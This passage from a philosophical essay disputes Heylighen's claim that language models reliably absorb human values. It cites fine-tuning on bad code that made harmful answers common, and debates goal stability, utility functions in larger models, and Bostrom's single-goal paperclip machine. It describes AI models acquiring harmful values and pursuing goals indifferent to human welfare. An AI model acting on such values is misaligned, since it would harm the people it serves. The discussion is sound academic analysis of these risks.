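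The experiment challenges Heylighen's view that language models pick up human values from human writing. A model asked to finish a sentence that begins "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly say something like "wrong". Heylighen thinks there is no chance that a model asked to plan a paperclip factory would suggest using human flesh as raw material. That may be true of the models he has in mind. But answers that had been practically impossible became common after training on 6,000 examples of bad code, so human writing does not permanently fix a model's values.

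Heylighen's evolutionary argument is more interesting for the question of changing goals. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Evolution has given animals many such quick judgments, which often conflict. For example, when a twig cracks, fear can override whatever the animal was pursuing. He thinks this inconsistency makes living things adaptable, and that a truly intelligent machine would need to be just as flexible. Such a machine would not behave like Gandhi in the argument about the pill, because it would have no single present goal by which to judge a change.

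This seems a fair description of people, and perhaps of language models. But an animal that runs from a noise has switched from one aim to another without considering whether either is worth having. The history of animals also doesn't show that engineers couldn't build a different kind of mind. Heylighen allows that a misguided company might build a machine that single-mindedly pursues one goal, but expects it to be too rigid to achieve much.

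He also says that nobody could reduce a language model's many values to a single utility function. That is hard to reconcile with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that such a function fits models better as they get larger. He could answer that the researchers asked every question in the same format, whereas a model's inconsistency shows up across different conversations.

Heylighen cites studies from 2023 and 2026 to support his view that models get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning generally. Such improvement may not show that intelligence brings moral insight, although a realist might take it that way. A person can be excellent at analysing moral dilemmas without caring how they turn out, and the models were trained on what people wrote about such dilemmas.

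Experiments of this kind cannot show whether some ends are more rational than others. Suppose every capable model came to care about human welfare. A realist could say the models had discovered its value, while a sceptic could say they had picked up the concern from people. If a very capable model instead cared only about paperclips, the sceptic would call its goal no less rational than any other, and the realist would say the model had missed the value of human welfare. Both could still agree that engineers had built the kind of machine Bostrom said was possible.
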